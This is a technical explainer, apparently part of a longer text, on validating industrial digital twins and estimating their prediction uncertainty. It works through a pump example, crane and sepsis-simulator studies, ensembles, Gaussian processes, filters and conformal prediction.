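The table shows the usual metrics for the ten pump residuals from the CUSUM example. In it, e is the absolute difference between measured and predicted temperature, P is the predicted temperature, taken as 79 °C throughout, and σ is the expected spread, 1 °C.

| Metric | Formula | Ten pump readings | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error (RMSE) | √(mean of e²) | 1.25 °C | Ignores the sign of the error |
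| Mean normalised distance | mean of e/σ | 1.11 | Unstable when σ is near zero |
| Total normalised distance | √(mean of (e/σ)²) | 1.25 | Same, and more sensitive to single points |
| Average relative error | mean of e/P | 1.4% | Unstable when P is near zero |
| Maximum relative error | largest e/P | 2.7% | Depends on one reading |

Relative errors suit temperatures badly. The same 2.7% becomes 0.6% if somebody converts the readings to kelvin.

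A tolerance should come from the decision that the twin informs. Mertens and Denil quote a textbook view that a valid simulation leads to decisions similar to those that experiments on the real system would support. For the pump, one can work backwards from the decision. Suppose the twin lets the pump run whenever the predicted temperature is at most 82 °C, and the owner accepts a 2.5% chance that the bearing exceeds 85 °C at that prediction. If the residuals are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the requirement is

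82 + μ + 1.96σ ≤ 85, or μ + 1.96σ ≤ 3.

The mean residual is allowed to reach 1.04 °C if σ is 1 °C, but only 0.45 °C if σ is 1.3 °C. Both the mean and σ have to be calculated from readings taken when the prediction was near 82 °C, because averages over a cool night are a poor guide to their values at that temperature. RMSE can't be used to check this tolerance, because it is the same whether the bearing runs 1.1 °C hotter than predicted, which breaks the requirement, or 1.1 °C cooler, which is safe.

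Many researchers base the tolerance on normal operation. Lucio and colleagues describe one group that chose ad hoc limits on mean differences and another that used a control chart with limits at three standard deviations. They prefer control charts because the false-alarm probability is explicit. Either kind of limit shows only whether the twin performs as it used to.

### A test on a laboratory crane

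Mertens and Denil tried the whole procedure on a model gantry crane, about a tenth the size of a harbour crane, which carries a miniature container from side to side. Its twin is a set of differential equations for the crane's motion, with no learned component. Before each move, a program uses these equations to plan an optimal path. The crane follows the path, and another program compares the logged position, speed and swing angle with repeated simulations of the move.

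They first studied the metrics in simulation. They gave the model rope lengths between 10% too short and 10% too long, in half-percent steps, and ran each one 30 times. Every metric for the swing angle increased with the error in rope length, so all of them looked usable.

They wanted to imitate worn cart bearings, which lower the top speed, on the real crane. Tightening the cart's adjustment screws could imitate the wear, but they found it hard to return the screws exactly to their original setting. They left the crane unchanged and instead raised the maximum speed in the model, normally 0.281 m/s, by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20%, with ten runs at each level. The tolerance for each metric was the largest value from ten normal runs.

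| Metric | Smallest speed error detected from position | From speed | From swing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean normalised distance | 10% | 10% | about 20% |
| Total normalised distance | not reliable | not reliable | not reliable |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | not reliable |
| Maximum relative error | not reliable | large errors only | large errors only |

The simulation study had shown no sign of these failures. Mertens and Denil suspect that their own shortcut caused them. Raising the speed in the model also changed the planned path, so the crane's movement differed somewhat from the one used to set the tolerances. The swing angle also keeps returning to zero, where relative errors become unstable, although they left out the worst points.

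They then re-estimated the maximum speed from the 50 faulty runs. The estimates averaged 0.294 m/s, about 4% above the measured 0.282 m/s (the paper gives 2.4%). With a better starting guess, the average was 0.279 m/s. The repair therefore depended on someone already knowing roughly what had changed.

The experiment is encouraging evidence for continuous validation, but it is small. For each combination of metric and quantity, the next normal run has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding the largest of ten earlier values, if the runs are independent. Mertens and Denil had no second set of normal runs to check this. A crane making hundreds of moves a day would need tolerances based on far more runs. It would also work outdoors, where a gust of wind could trigger the same alarm as a worn bearing.

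### Correlated readings and effective sample size

The pump supplies 144 readings a day, which sounds like plenty for estimating the mean residual. But correlation between successive residuals inflates the variance of their mean by the same factor as for the sums in CUSUM, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbours. The n readings are therefore worth only about

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

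independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, the pump's effective sample size is 144 × 0.2/1.8 = 16.

The difference can change the verdict. Suppose the mean residual over one day is 0.7 °C and the tolerance is the 1.04 °C derived above. If an engineer treats the 144 readings as independent, the 95% margin is ±0.16 °C and the twin passes. With 16 effective readings, the margin is ±0.49 °C, so the true mean could be as high as 1.19 °C and the day's data are inconclusive. A week of data has an effective size of 112 and a margin of ±0.19 °C, which is narrow enough to reach a verdict, provided the pump did not change during the week.

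Sampling faster barely increases the number of effectively independent readings. With one reading a minute, the correlation between neighbouring readings rises to about 0.98, so the 1,440 daily readings are still equivalent to about 16 independent ones. This number also depends on the quantity being estimated, and is about 32 for the standard deviation of normally distributed residuals.

The length of the averaging period is a compromise. Chen and colleagues note that frequent checks react to passing disturbances, while long batches can hide the start of a lasting change. Infrequent checks can also miss a whole period of wrong predictions. After Marquardt and colleagues put the missing backup workstation back into their simulated production line, a test found no significant difference from the uncorrected shadow (p = 0.947), so a check made only then would not have revealed the earlier errors.

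### Missing labels and unvisited conditions

Replay needs measured outcomes to compare with the model's predictions, and for some twins these arrive late or never. Chen and colleagues point out that a defect classifier often needs a person to label its cases, so validation may have to wait until the machine stops. In the meantime, a drift detector on the inputs can give some warning. For estimates of remaining life, engineers can also check whether successive predictions are consistent. If a model predicts that a bearing will last another 4,000 hours, it should predict about 3,500 after 500 hours of the expected use. If it still predicts 4,000, something is wrong. However, a model can pass this check even if its predictions are always off by the same amount.

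Even when labels arrive promptly, the data cover only the conditions that the asset has visited. Designers can plan experiments across the whole operating range, but Mertens and Denil assume that nobody can do this once the asset is in service, because maintenance usually fills the scheduled downtime. A practical alternative is to validate each range of conditions separately. Lucio and colleagues describe a method that groups a twin's data by operating regime and tests each group. If the pump spends 2% of its time near 84 °C, that group gains about three readings a day, perhaps all from one hot afternoon. The validation record should therefore give the number of separate visits to each regime next to the error, and mark the group as untested until there are enough visits.

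### Prediction error, decisions and the whole twin

A small prediction error doesn't guarantee good control. Chen and colleagues observe that a surrogate's RMSE may be only weakly related to how closely a controller keeps the asset to its target, which makes any single RMSE threshold hard to justify. The scale of the error may also change after an update or in new conditions. The relationship may be weak partly because a controller chooses by comparing actions. If the pump's network predicts 1 °C too low at every speed, the ranking of the speeds stays the same, though the controller may let the bearing get too hot. If the network is right on average but underestimates how much a lower speed cools the bearing, the controller may slow the pump far more than necessary. Frequent replanning from new readings also corrects some errors before they do harm.

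Engineers can score the twin's decisions as well as its predictions. For the pump, they would count how often the twin allowed it to run and the bearing then exceeded 85 °C. The opposite mistake, slowing the pump needlessly, is harder to count because nobody can measure how hot the bearing would have become at full speed.

A twin can perform poorly even when each of its components tests well. Chen and colleagues describe a loop containing a state estimator, a surrogate and a decision program, where errors pass from one to the next. Suppose the pump's Kalman filter smooths out noise so heavily that its temperature estimate lags 1.5 °C behind during a fast rise, which is acceptable on a display. The network passes its own test because the testers gave it correct temperatures. Connected to the filter, it predicts about 1.35 °C too low when the bearing is heating fastest. Only replaying raw sensor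 data through the complete chain would reveal this error.

Component tests still help locate the fault. Lucio and colleagues found that most monitoring methods signal a mismatch without showing which part of the model caused it, and they expect operators to come to ignore such alarms.

### Why matching past data does not validate "what if" predictions

Suppose a planner wants to know how hot the bearing would get if the pump ran at high speed tomorrow. On half the days, the bearing makes a grinding noise that operators can hear but no sensor records. At high speed, the bearing reaches 80 °C on quiet days and would reach 88 °C on noisy ones. The operators therefore run the pump at high speed only on quiet days.

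Every record of high speed then shows 80 °C. A twin that predicts 80 °C matches these records exactly, but if someone ordered high speed every day, the average would be 84 °C. A twin that correctly predicted that average would look 4 °C wrong, even with more records of the same kind.

Statisticians call the noise an unmeasured confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2023) gives a similar example with cars. Drivers who know their brake pads are old avoid braking hard, so the records show hard braking only on cars with new pads, where it works well.

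"Causal Falsification of Digital Twins" defines a twin as interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions and almost every starting condition, its outputs have the same distribution as the outcomes that would follow if someone took those actions. A standard result in causal inference is that if people sometimes chose actions other than the ones being assessed, even infinitely many records fit more than one account of what would have happened in those cases under the assessed actions. Observational data alone therefore can't certify that a twin is interventionally correct, but they can prove some twins wrong.

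### Falsifying a twin with causal bounds

The method starts from an idea that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Let Y be an outcome that always lies between y_lo and y_up. In each record, keep the measured Y if the operators took the actions in question, and enter y_lo if they didn't. The average of these values is Q_lo. Entering y_up instead gives Q_up. The true average Q under those actions must satisfy

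Q_lo ≤ Q ≤ Q_up,

whatever the operators knew. If the bearing temperature always lies between 70 and 90 °C, then with high speed on half the days and an average of 80 °C on those days, Q_lo is (80 + 70)/2 = 75 °C and Q_up is (80 + 90)/2 = 85 °C. A twin that predicts an average of 87 °C is wrong. The twins that predict 80 and 84 °C both survive, although only one is correct.

The width of the range is (y_up − y_lo) multiplied by the share of records in which people acted differently. If the operators had chosen high speed on 90% of days and the average result had been the same, the range would have been 79 to 81 °C. Long sequences of actions are a problem because few records follow any one of them to the end.

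Cornish and colleagues extend Manski's bounds so that users can narrow the group by readings taken along the way. The original bounds don't allow this directly, because nobody knows what a patient's or a pump's later readings would have been under other actions. Under the extended bounds, a record stays in the group if its readings fit the group's definition for as long as its actions followed the tested sequence. People's actions are often more predictable within such a group, which narrows the range. Cornish and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve these bounds without adding assumptions.

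To test a twin, they run it from the recorded starting points with the chosen actions, using each starting point at most once, and average the results. Both this average and the bounds come from limited samples, so each gets a margin from Hoeffding's inequality,

(y_up − y_lo) · √(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

where n is the number of records or runs and α the accepted probability of a false rejection. The test rejects the twin only if its average lies outside the bounds by more than both margins together. With 200 days of pump records, 200 runs and α = 0.05, each margin is 1.9 °C, and the test would reject only averages above 88.8 °C or below 71.2 °C. That is a high price for avoiding assumptions about why the operators acted as they did.

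### The test on a model of sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used the first four hours of treatment for 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, sorted into 25 combinations.

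The researchers used data from 583 patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities, such as heart rate and blood sodium. They then tested these hypotheses by comparing data from another 11,094 patients with 26,115 simulated patients. They corrected for the number of tests so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

| Quantity | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
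|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Blood sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Blood potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

The rejections also revealed the direction of the errors. Pulse consistently gave chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. A developer can act on that, and a doctor can rely less on those outputs for patients of this kind. (To keep the bounds narrow, Cornish and colleagues cut off each quantity at its 20th and 80th percentiles, so the tests concern averages of these trimmed values.)

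Comparing the simulations directly with the records would have been misleading. Of two bicarbonate cases, the test rejected the twin only in the one where the simulated averages were closer to the recorded averages. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked almost the same, but the test rejected the twin for only one pair.

The test treats the twin as a black box, so it would work equally well on a neural network. Passing it proves little, because a wrong twin can stay within wide bounds. The test assumes that the process doesn't change between the test and later use, and that the records are independent. Records from thousands of patients come closer to being independent than records from one pump's long history, so the method probably suits a fleet of similar machines better than an individual asset.

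Cornish and colleagues explain that hidden reasons cause no bias when each action depends only on recorded information and possibly independent randomness. Engineers can meet this condition with an automatic controller that uses only logged readings, an option hospitals often lack. The records must still include different actions under similar conditions. If the controller always slows the pump at 83 °C, the records contain no examples of full speed at that temperature. Small random speed changes would add some variety at moderate temperatures, but few owners would allow them close to 85 °C. "What if" predictions there have to rely on physics or on tests of a similar pump that the owner is willing to damage.

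## Estimating how uncertain each prediction is

Validation measures a twin's error over many predictions, but an operator acting on one prediction needs to know how wrong that one could be. The pump's residuals had a standard deviation of 1 °C at acceptance, averaged over the conditions of that period. A prediction of 82 °C is less reliable when the incoming water is at 30 °C, a temperature absent from the network's training data, than when it is at 20 °C. Several methods estimate the uncertainty of each prediction while the twin runs. They measure different things, and most give ranges that are too narrow in unfamiliar conditions.

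### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, is large for the pump's network at a water temperature of 30 °C, and a few weeks of hot-weather records would remove much of it. More records don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise, but they do give a better estimate of its size.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. Suppose the temperature of the pump room affects the bearing but is not one of the network's inputs, and it accounts for 0.6 of the residual variance of 1. For this network the 0.6 is aleatoric, because ten more years of the same records would not reduce it. If the owner installs a room thermometer and retrains the network with the new input, the aleatoric variance falls to 0.4. The network now has to learn the effect of room temperature, and its uncertainty about that effect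 is at first epistemic. The division has changed even though the pump has not, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention. Chen and colleagues give the example of a material property, whose uncertainty is epistemic if the property has one fixed but unknown value and aleatoric if it varies from part to part.

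The division still helps an owner decide what to pay for. Collecting more records can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while handling aleatoric uncertainty requires a better sensor, an extra input or a wider safety margin.

### A deep ensemble for the pump

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and the same training data but different random starting weights. For each input, member m outputs a predicted mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². The twin combines them as

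total variance = mean of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

The first term estimates the aleatoric part, and the second estimates the epistemic part. Suppose the pump's ensemble has five members, which predict 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 °C, each with a noise variance of 1. Their mean is 80 °C, and the squared deviations from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. The total variance is 1 + 2 = 3, so the standard deviation is 1.73 °C.

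If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval is 80 ± 3.4 °C and the chance of exceeding 85 °C is about 0.2%. With a single network that predicted 80 °C with a noise variance of 1, the estimated chance would be about one in 3.5 million. But an epistemic variance estimated from only five members could easily be wrong by 70%. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five is still the common choice because each additional member brings less improvement.

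The members disagree for the same reason as the sampled networks in the D3M drift detector, but their differences come from random starting weights.

The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Each member's error is b + dₘ, where b is an error that all members share and dₘ is the member's own. The variance of the predictions depends only on the dₘ, because b shifts every prediction equally. Shared errors are likely, since the members were trained on readings from the same thermometer and lack the same inputs. The members may also extrapolate alike. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, point out that networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units continue in straight lines beyond the data, and that these lines may or may not diverge.

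Bearing wear can make every member of an ensemble wrong in the same way. Suppose all five members predict 80 °C with a noise variance of 1, but wear has raised the true average to 82 °C. The 95% interval runs from 78.0 to 82.0 °C and contains only 48% of the measurements. So although disagreement among the members is a reason for caution, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Members disagree less when they share weights to save computation. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a study in which the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, were nearly identical and behaved much like a single model.

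### Gaussian processes, dropout, Laplace and quantiles

A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. For a new input x\*, the model gives a normal distribution with variance

σ²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k\* + σₙ².

K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, k\* holds those between x\* and each training input, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, the second is the amount that the data remove, and the third is the aleatoric uncertainty. Far from the data, k\* and the second term approach zero, so the variance returns to its starting value and the predicted mean returns to the one the engineer first assumed.

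The kernel determines how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Suppose a model has one noise-free training record, at a water temperature of 24 °C, and a starting standard deviation of 5 °C. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation at 30 °C is 4.95 °C if the length scale, the distance over which correlation fades, is 3 °C, and 2.4 °C if it is 12 °C. Records from cool weather may not show which length scale is right for hot weather.

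Training an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of readings, and a year of pump data has 52,560 readings. For datasets this large, engineers use an approximation based on a few hundred representative points. Training time matters less when the data come from simulations that take a lot of computing, because there are few runs to train on. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) favours Gaussian processes for up to roughly a thousand simulator runs, and ensembles or dropout for larger datasets.

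Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off units when the deployed network makes predictions. The twin sends the same input through the network perhaps 100 times, with different units off each time, and combines the results as if they came from an ensemble, although every pass uses the same set of weights. The spread of the results depends on the dropout rate, which also controls how closely the network fits its training data, so adjusting the rate for one affects the other. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

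The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. Around the trained weights the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and a steep bowl means that the data leave little freedom in the weights. The method treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a covariance matrix Σ equal to the inverse of the bowl's curvature. The variance of a prediction is then approximately

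g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x) + σₙ²,

where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. Σ has an entry for every pair of weights, so engineers usually apply the method to the last layer only. They can add it to an installed network without retraining. This version takes the earlier layers as certain, and if those layers turn an unfamiliar reading into familiar internal values, the variance stays small.

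Quantile regression estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The network directly outputs, for example, the values that 2.5% and 97.5% of measurements should stay below. For a quantile q at level τ, training minimises the pinball loss:

τ (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.975, a measurement 1 °C above q adds 39 times as much to the loss as one 1 °C below it, so the loss is smallest when only 2.5% of measurements lie above q. The interval can be asymmetric, which helps if a bearing runs far too hot more often than far too cool. But the method doesn't account for uncertainty due to a lack of training data, and outside the training range the two curves extrapolate as arbitrarily as any other network output. Estimating extreme quantiles also takes a lot of data. The pump gives about 1,050 readings a year near 84 °C, and only about 26 of them lie above the 97.5% quantile.

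### Filters for the twin's state

These methods take the pump's present state as given, but the filter that estimates it can attach an uncertainty to it as well. Suppose the network's 79.0 °C prediction for 10:10 has variance 0.75 and the thermometer's noise has variance 0.25, which together make the residual variance of 1 seen at acceptance. When the sensor reads 79.6 °C, a Kalman filter computes the weight

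K = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75,

moves the estimate to 79.0 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 79.45 °C, and reduces its variance to (1 − 0.75) × 0.75 = 0.19. The next prediction has variance 0.9² × 0.19 + Q, where 0.9 is the network's sensitivity to the latest bearing temperature and Q is the variance of its own error. Q = 0.6 brings the figure back to 0.75.

The variance calculation uses no measured temperatures, so it would give 0.19 even if the sensor had read 90 °C. A standard Kalman filter therefore reports the same variance as the bearing wears, unless someone monitors the residuals and raises Q. An ensemble could supply a separate Q for each prediction, but neither Q nor the filter's variance would then include errors that the ensemble's members share.

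A particle filter replaces the single estimate with a large set of guesses, so it can represent lopsided or multi-peaked uncertainty. Ward, Choudhary and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous calibration of a digital twin*, used one for a salad farm in disused tunnels under London. A physics model predicts the humidity in the tunnels, but nobody knows the exact ventilation rate or air speed. The filter works as follows:

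1. Draw 1,000 pairs of values for the two unknowns. Each pair is a particle.
2. Predict the humidity for each pair, with a fast Gaussian process in place of the full simulation.
3. Weight each pair by how well its prediction fits the new measurement.
4. Draw a new set of 1,000 in proportion to the weights, and repeat with the next measurement.

The spread of the particles represents the remaining uncertainty. In a test on simulated data, the ventilation rate fell from 4 to 2 air changes an hour halfway through, and the filter detected the change. It did not detect the change when the researchers added noise about as large as the change's effect on humidity. On 118 real measurements from August to October 2018, the filter's parameters reproduced the humidity much better than fixed parameters did. But the filter's parameters did not clearly follow the known changes to the ventilation settings,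 and the spread of the predictions grew over the months.

| Method | Uncertainty it measures | Computing cost | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Epistemic, plus a constant noise level | Training time grows with the cube of the number of readings | Widens up to a limit set by the kernel |
| Deep ensemble | Both | Five trainings, five runs per prediction | Widens only if members extrapolate differently |
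| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic, or both if the network also outputs a noise variance | One training, about 100 runs per prediction | Often too narrow |
| Laplace, last layer | Epistemic, plus a noise level | Small addition after training | Misses errors in earlier layers |
| Quantile regression | Aleatoric | One training, one run | Doesn't widen reliably |
| Kalman filter | Uncertainty of the state, given assumed noise levels | A few matrix operations per reading | Width follows the assumed model error |
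| Particle filter | Uncertainty of states or parameters | One model run per particle and reading | Can't match readings outside the range its model can produce |

For a pump with one prediction every ten minutes, all of these methods take negligible time to run, except a particle filter on a slow simulation. Ward and colleagues' filter took about 20 seconds per measurement.

### Parameter error and model discrepancy

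The farm's filter found parameter values that made the model fit, and they may not have been the true ones. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a model that allows for this:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

or measurement = simulator + discrepancy + noise. Here x stands for the operating conditions and θ for the simulator's unknown parameters, such as a friction coefficient. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic error that remains even with the best parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process and estimated it together with θ.

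Leaving δ out can make the parameters and predictions biased and overconfident, according to work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan cited in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026). The fit distorts θ to make up for the missing physics. As records accumulate, the stated uncertainty of θ shrinks around the wrong value.

Including δ creates a different problem, because different combinations of θ and δ can fit the same records equally well. Suppose the pump's simulator sets the bearing temperature to the water temperature plus θ for every 1,000 rpm of shaft speed. All the records come from speeds between 2,000 and 3,000 rpm with water at 20 °C, and they show a rise of 20 °C per 1,000 rpm. Both θ = 20 with no discrepancy and θ = 18 with a discrepancy of 2 °C per 1,000 rpm fit these records perfectly. Both versions predict 80 °C at 3,000 rpm, and more records from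 the same speeds cannot distinguish them. At 3,500 rpm, the first predicts 90 °C. If the Gaussian process for δ has faded to zero by that speed, the second predicts 83 °C, which is below the limit.

*Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) gives the same general explanation, that several combinations of parameter and discrepancy produce identical field data. The choice between them then depends on what the engineer assumed about δ beforehand, and according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the influence of those assumptions on θ can persist no matter how much data arrive. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) found the approach unstable for estimating θ but more robust for predicting the measured response, much as both pump models agree at 3,000 rpm. The problem is therefore more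 serious for an engineer who judges wear from θ than for an operator who wants to predict tomorrow's temperature at a normal speed.

Extra kinds of measurement can help. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists the use of several outputs or operating conditions. For the pump, θ = 18 implies 10% less frictional heating than θ = 20, so a torque sensor might show which value is right.

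The full method is rarely used in running twins because it takes too long to compute. In Ward and colleagues' simulated test, it took more than six hours for 40 measurements, while the particle filter took 13 minutes. It also assumes that θ is constant, so it estimated a ventilation rate about midway between the two true values. Its estimate of the discrepancy, δ, was still useful. On the real data, δ was negative when the grow lights were on, which suggests that the model predicted too much humidity at those times and may help identify which part of the physics to improve.

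### Calibration

A method for producing prediction intervals is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that its 95% intervals contain the measurement 95% of the time. (Statisticians also use "calibration" for fitting a simulator's parameters.) The share of measurements that fall inside the intervals is called the coverage. The width of the intervals matters as well, because an interval from 0 to 200 °C would always contain the bearing temperature but would be too wide to be useful.

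None of the methods above guarantees calibration. Combining two of them doesn't either, as Chen and colleagues point out for epistemic and aleatoric bounds from separate models. Suppose a quantile network puts the pump's noise at ±1.96 °C, and an ensemble's disagreement gives ±2.77 °C. Adding the two gives ±4.73 °C. If both sources are normal and independent, the correct method is to add the variances, which gives ±3.39 °C, so the ±4.73 °C interval covers 99.4% of measurements instead of 95%. The sum can also be too narrow, because neither part includes errors that all the models share. And if the quantile network's noise estimate includes some of its own lack of fit, the sum counts that part twice. Chen and colleagues describe a controller whose designers added learned quantiles to a network's epistemic uncertainty and acknowledged that they used rules of thumb to balance the two.

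The two numbers in the ensemble's sum, 1 + 2 = 3, are at least both variances, but the total is calibrated only if the noise estimate and the spread of the members' predictions are both realistic. Engineers have to check this against measurements.

### Coverage on engineering data

Deep ensembles have the best reputation among these methods, largely because of tests such as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in which they generally held up better than dropout on artificially corrupted data. Those tests concerned classification, and engineering results are less favourable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a ten-member ensemble predicted the behaviour of a car's bumper beam more accurately than Monte Carlo dropout did. But its intervals of two standard deviations either side of the prediction covered only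 42.2% of the true values, against 100% for dropout, which shows that an ensemble can be badly overconfident. The figures come from five held-out simulations at one point on the beam, so they don't establish which method is better in general.

Lawal and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets and a target coverage of 95%. They tested every method on three kinds of test data. The first came from the same conditions as the training data. The second, a soft shift, covered the same range as the training data but clustered towards one end. The third was a hard shift, which in five datasets required predictions beyond the training range. For a ship's gas turbine, for example, the training data covered speeds up to 21 knots and the test data covered 24 to 27. The other two datasets introduced a new type of engine fault and a sensor's first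 winter in service.

| Method | Coverage, same conditions | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Average interval width, hard shift (share of the target's full range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Quantile regression network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27% |

Under soft shift, coverage looks tolerable on average but is lower in some subgroups. The ensemble's coverage was 91% overall but 81% in its worst subgroup, which on some datasets was the part furthest from the training data. Under hard shift, coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. The 11 methods that always gave an interval averaged 46% coverage on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the other two. A statistical test found no consistent ranking of the methods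 by interval quality (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets it had little power.

The Gaussian process led because its intervals were wide, and its results varied greatly with the kernel. On the ship data, one kernel gave 100% coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's range, which made them useless to an engineer. On building-heating data, switching from that kernel to the ones that did best on the training data raised coverage from 8% to 48%. On the winter sensor data, the only field deployment in the comparison, the Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage, at 71 to 72%.

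Methods based on decision trees failed because a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last branching point. After training on buildings with glazing of up to 25%, one such method predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for 40% glazing, the same value as for 25%. The true average was 25.4 kWh/m², and the method's prediction intervals contained 2% of the true values.

The ensemble's failure is easier to work with because its intervals, though too narrow under hard shift, still tended to be widest where the errors were largest. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65. For the pump, an engineer could use such widths to decide which predictions to check first, even without trusting their size. Multiplying all the widths by one factor, fitted to measurements from the new conditions, might restore the coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor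 fitted to the old conditions would still be right in the new ones.

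## Keeping prediction intervals accurate as conditions change

Ensembles and quantile networks often give intervals of the wrong width. One remedy is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s and which uses any model's past errors to set the width. Its mathematical guarantee of coverage requires past and new data to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order, and data from an ageing machine don't meet this condition. Statisticians have developed versions for changing conditions, but these either need extra information or give weaker guarantees.

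### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the records.
2. Run it on n other records, the calibration set, and compute the absolute residual |y − ŷ| for each.
3. Sort these residuals and take the one at position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the accepted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call its value q.
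4. For every new prediction ŷ, give the interval ŷ ± q.

With one day of pump records (n = 144) and α = 0.1, the position is 130.5 rounded up, so q is the 131st smallest residual. With only eight records, q would be the ninth smallest residual, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration records, and a finite 95% interval needs at least 19.

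Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof of the guarantee. It assumes that the n calibration residuals and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same in whatever order someone lists them. The new residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It lies inside the interval when its rank is k or lower, so if no two residuals are equal,

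P(covered) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the pump, this gives 131/145, or 90.3%. The proof holds even if the residuals are not normal and the network predicts poorly, because poor predictions just make the interval wide.

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the average over all operating conditions and all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. Conditional coverage, the coverage at one speed or water temperature, can be much lower. If the pump's intervals missed every reading near 84 °C, where it spends 2% of its time, but contained 91.8% of the others, overall coverage would still be 90%. Lawal and colleagues point out no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input from a finite amount of data.

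### Why an ageing machine breaks the condition

Exchangeability would hold if shuffling the pump's log didn't change its statistical properties. Wear breaks this condition because it tends to make the latest residuals the largest, so a new residual ranks high more often than the proof assumes. Correlation between successive readings also breaks the condition. If the residuals keep the same long-run distribution, a long calibration record still gives roughly the right average coverage, but the misses come in clusters.

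Engineers can make prediction intervals inaccurate by splitting records carelessly. Lawal and colleagues tested this when predicting the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals with a target of 95% covered 96% of the readings from new engines. When they set aside random rows instead, the network had trained on other readings from the same engines, and coverage fell to 90% overall and to 78% in the range of remaining life where it was lowest. These intervals were also about a quarter narrower, which made them look better. If a twin is meant for a new pump, an owner with 50 pumps should therefore calibrate on pumps that were not used to train the network.

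### The pump after a 1 °C shift

If the pump's acceptance residuals are normal and calibration data are plentiful, the 90% interval is ±1.645 °C. Once wear moves the mean residual from 0 to +1 °C, the interval's coverage becomes

Φ(1.645 − 1) − Φ(−1.645 − 1) = 0.740 − 0.004 = 0.736,

or about 74%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the same calculation for other shifts, together with the symmetric interval that would bring coverage back to 90%.

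| Mean residual | Coverage of ±1.645 °C | Interval needed for 90% | Readings above the top of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 90% | ±1.645 °C | 5% |
| 0.5 °C | 86% | ±1.84 °C | 9% |
| 1 °C | 74% | ±2.28 °C | 10% |
| 2 °C | 36% | ±3.28 °C | 10% |

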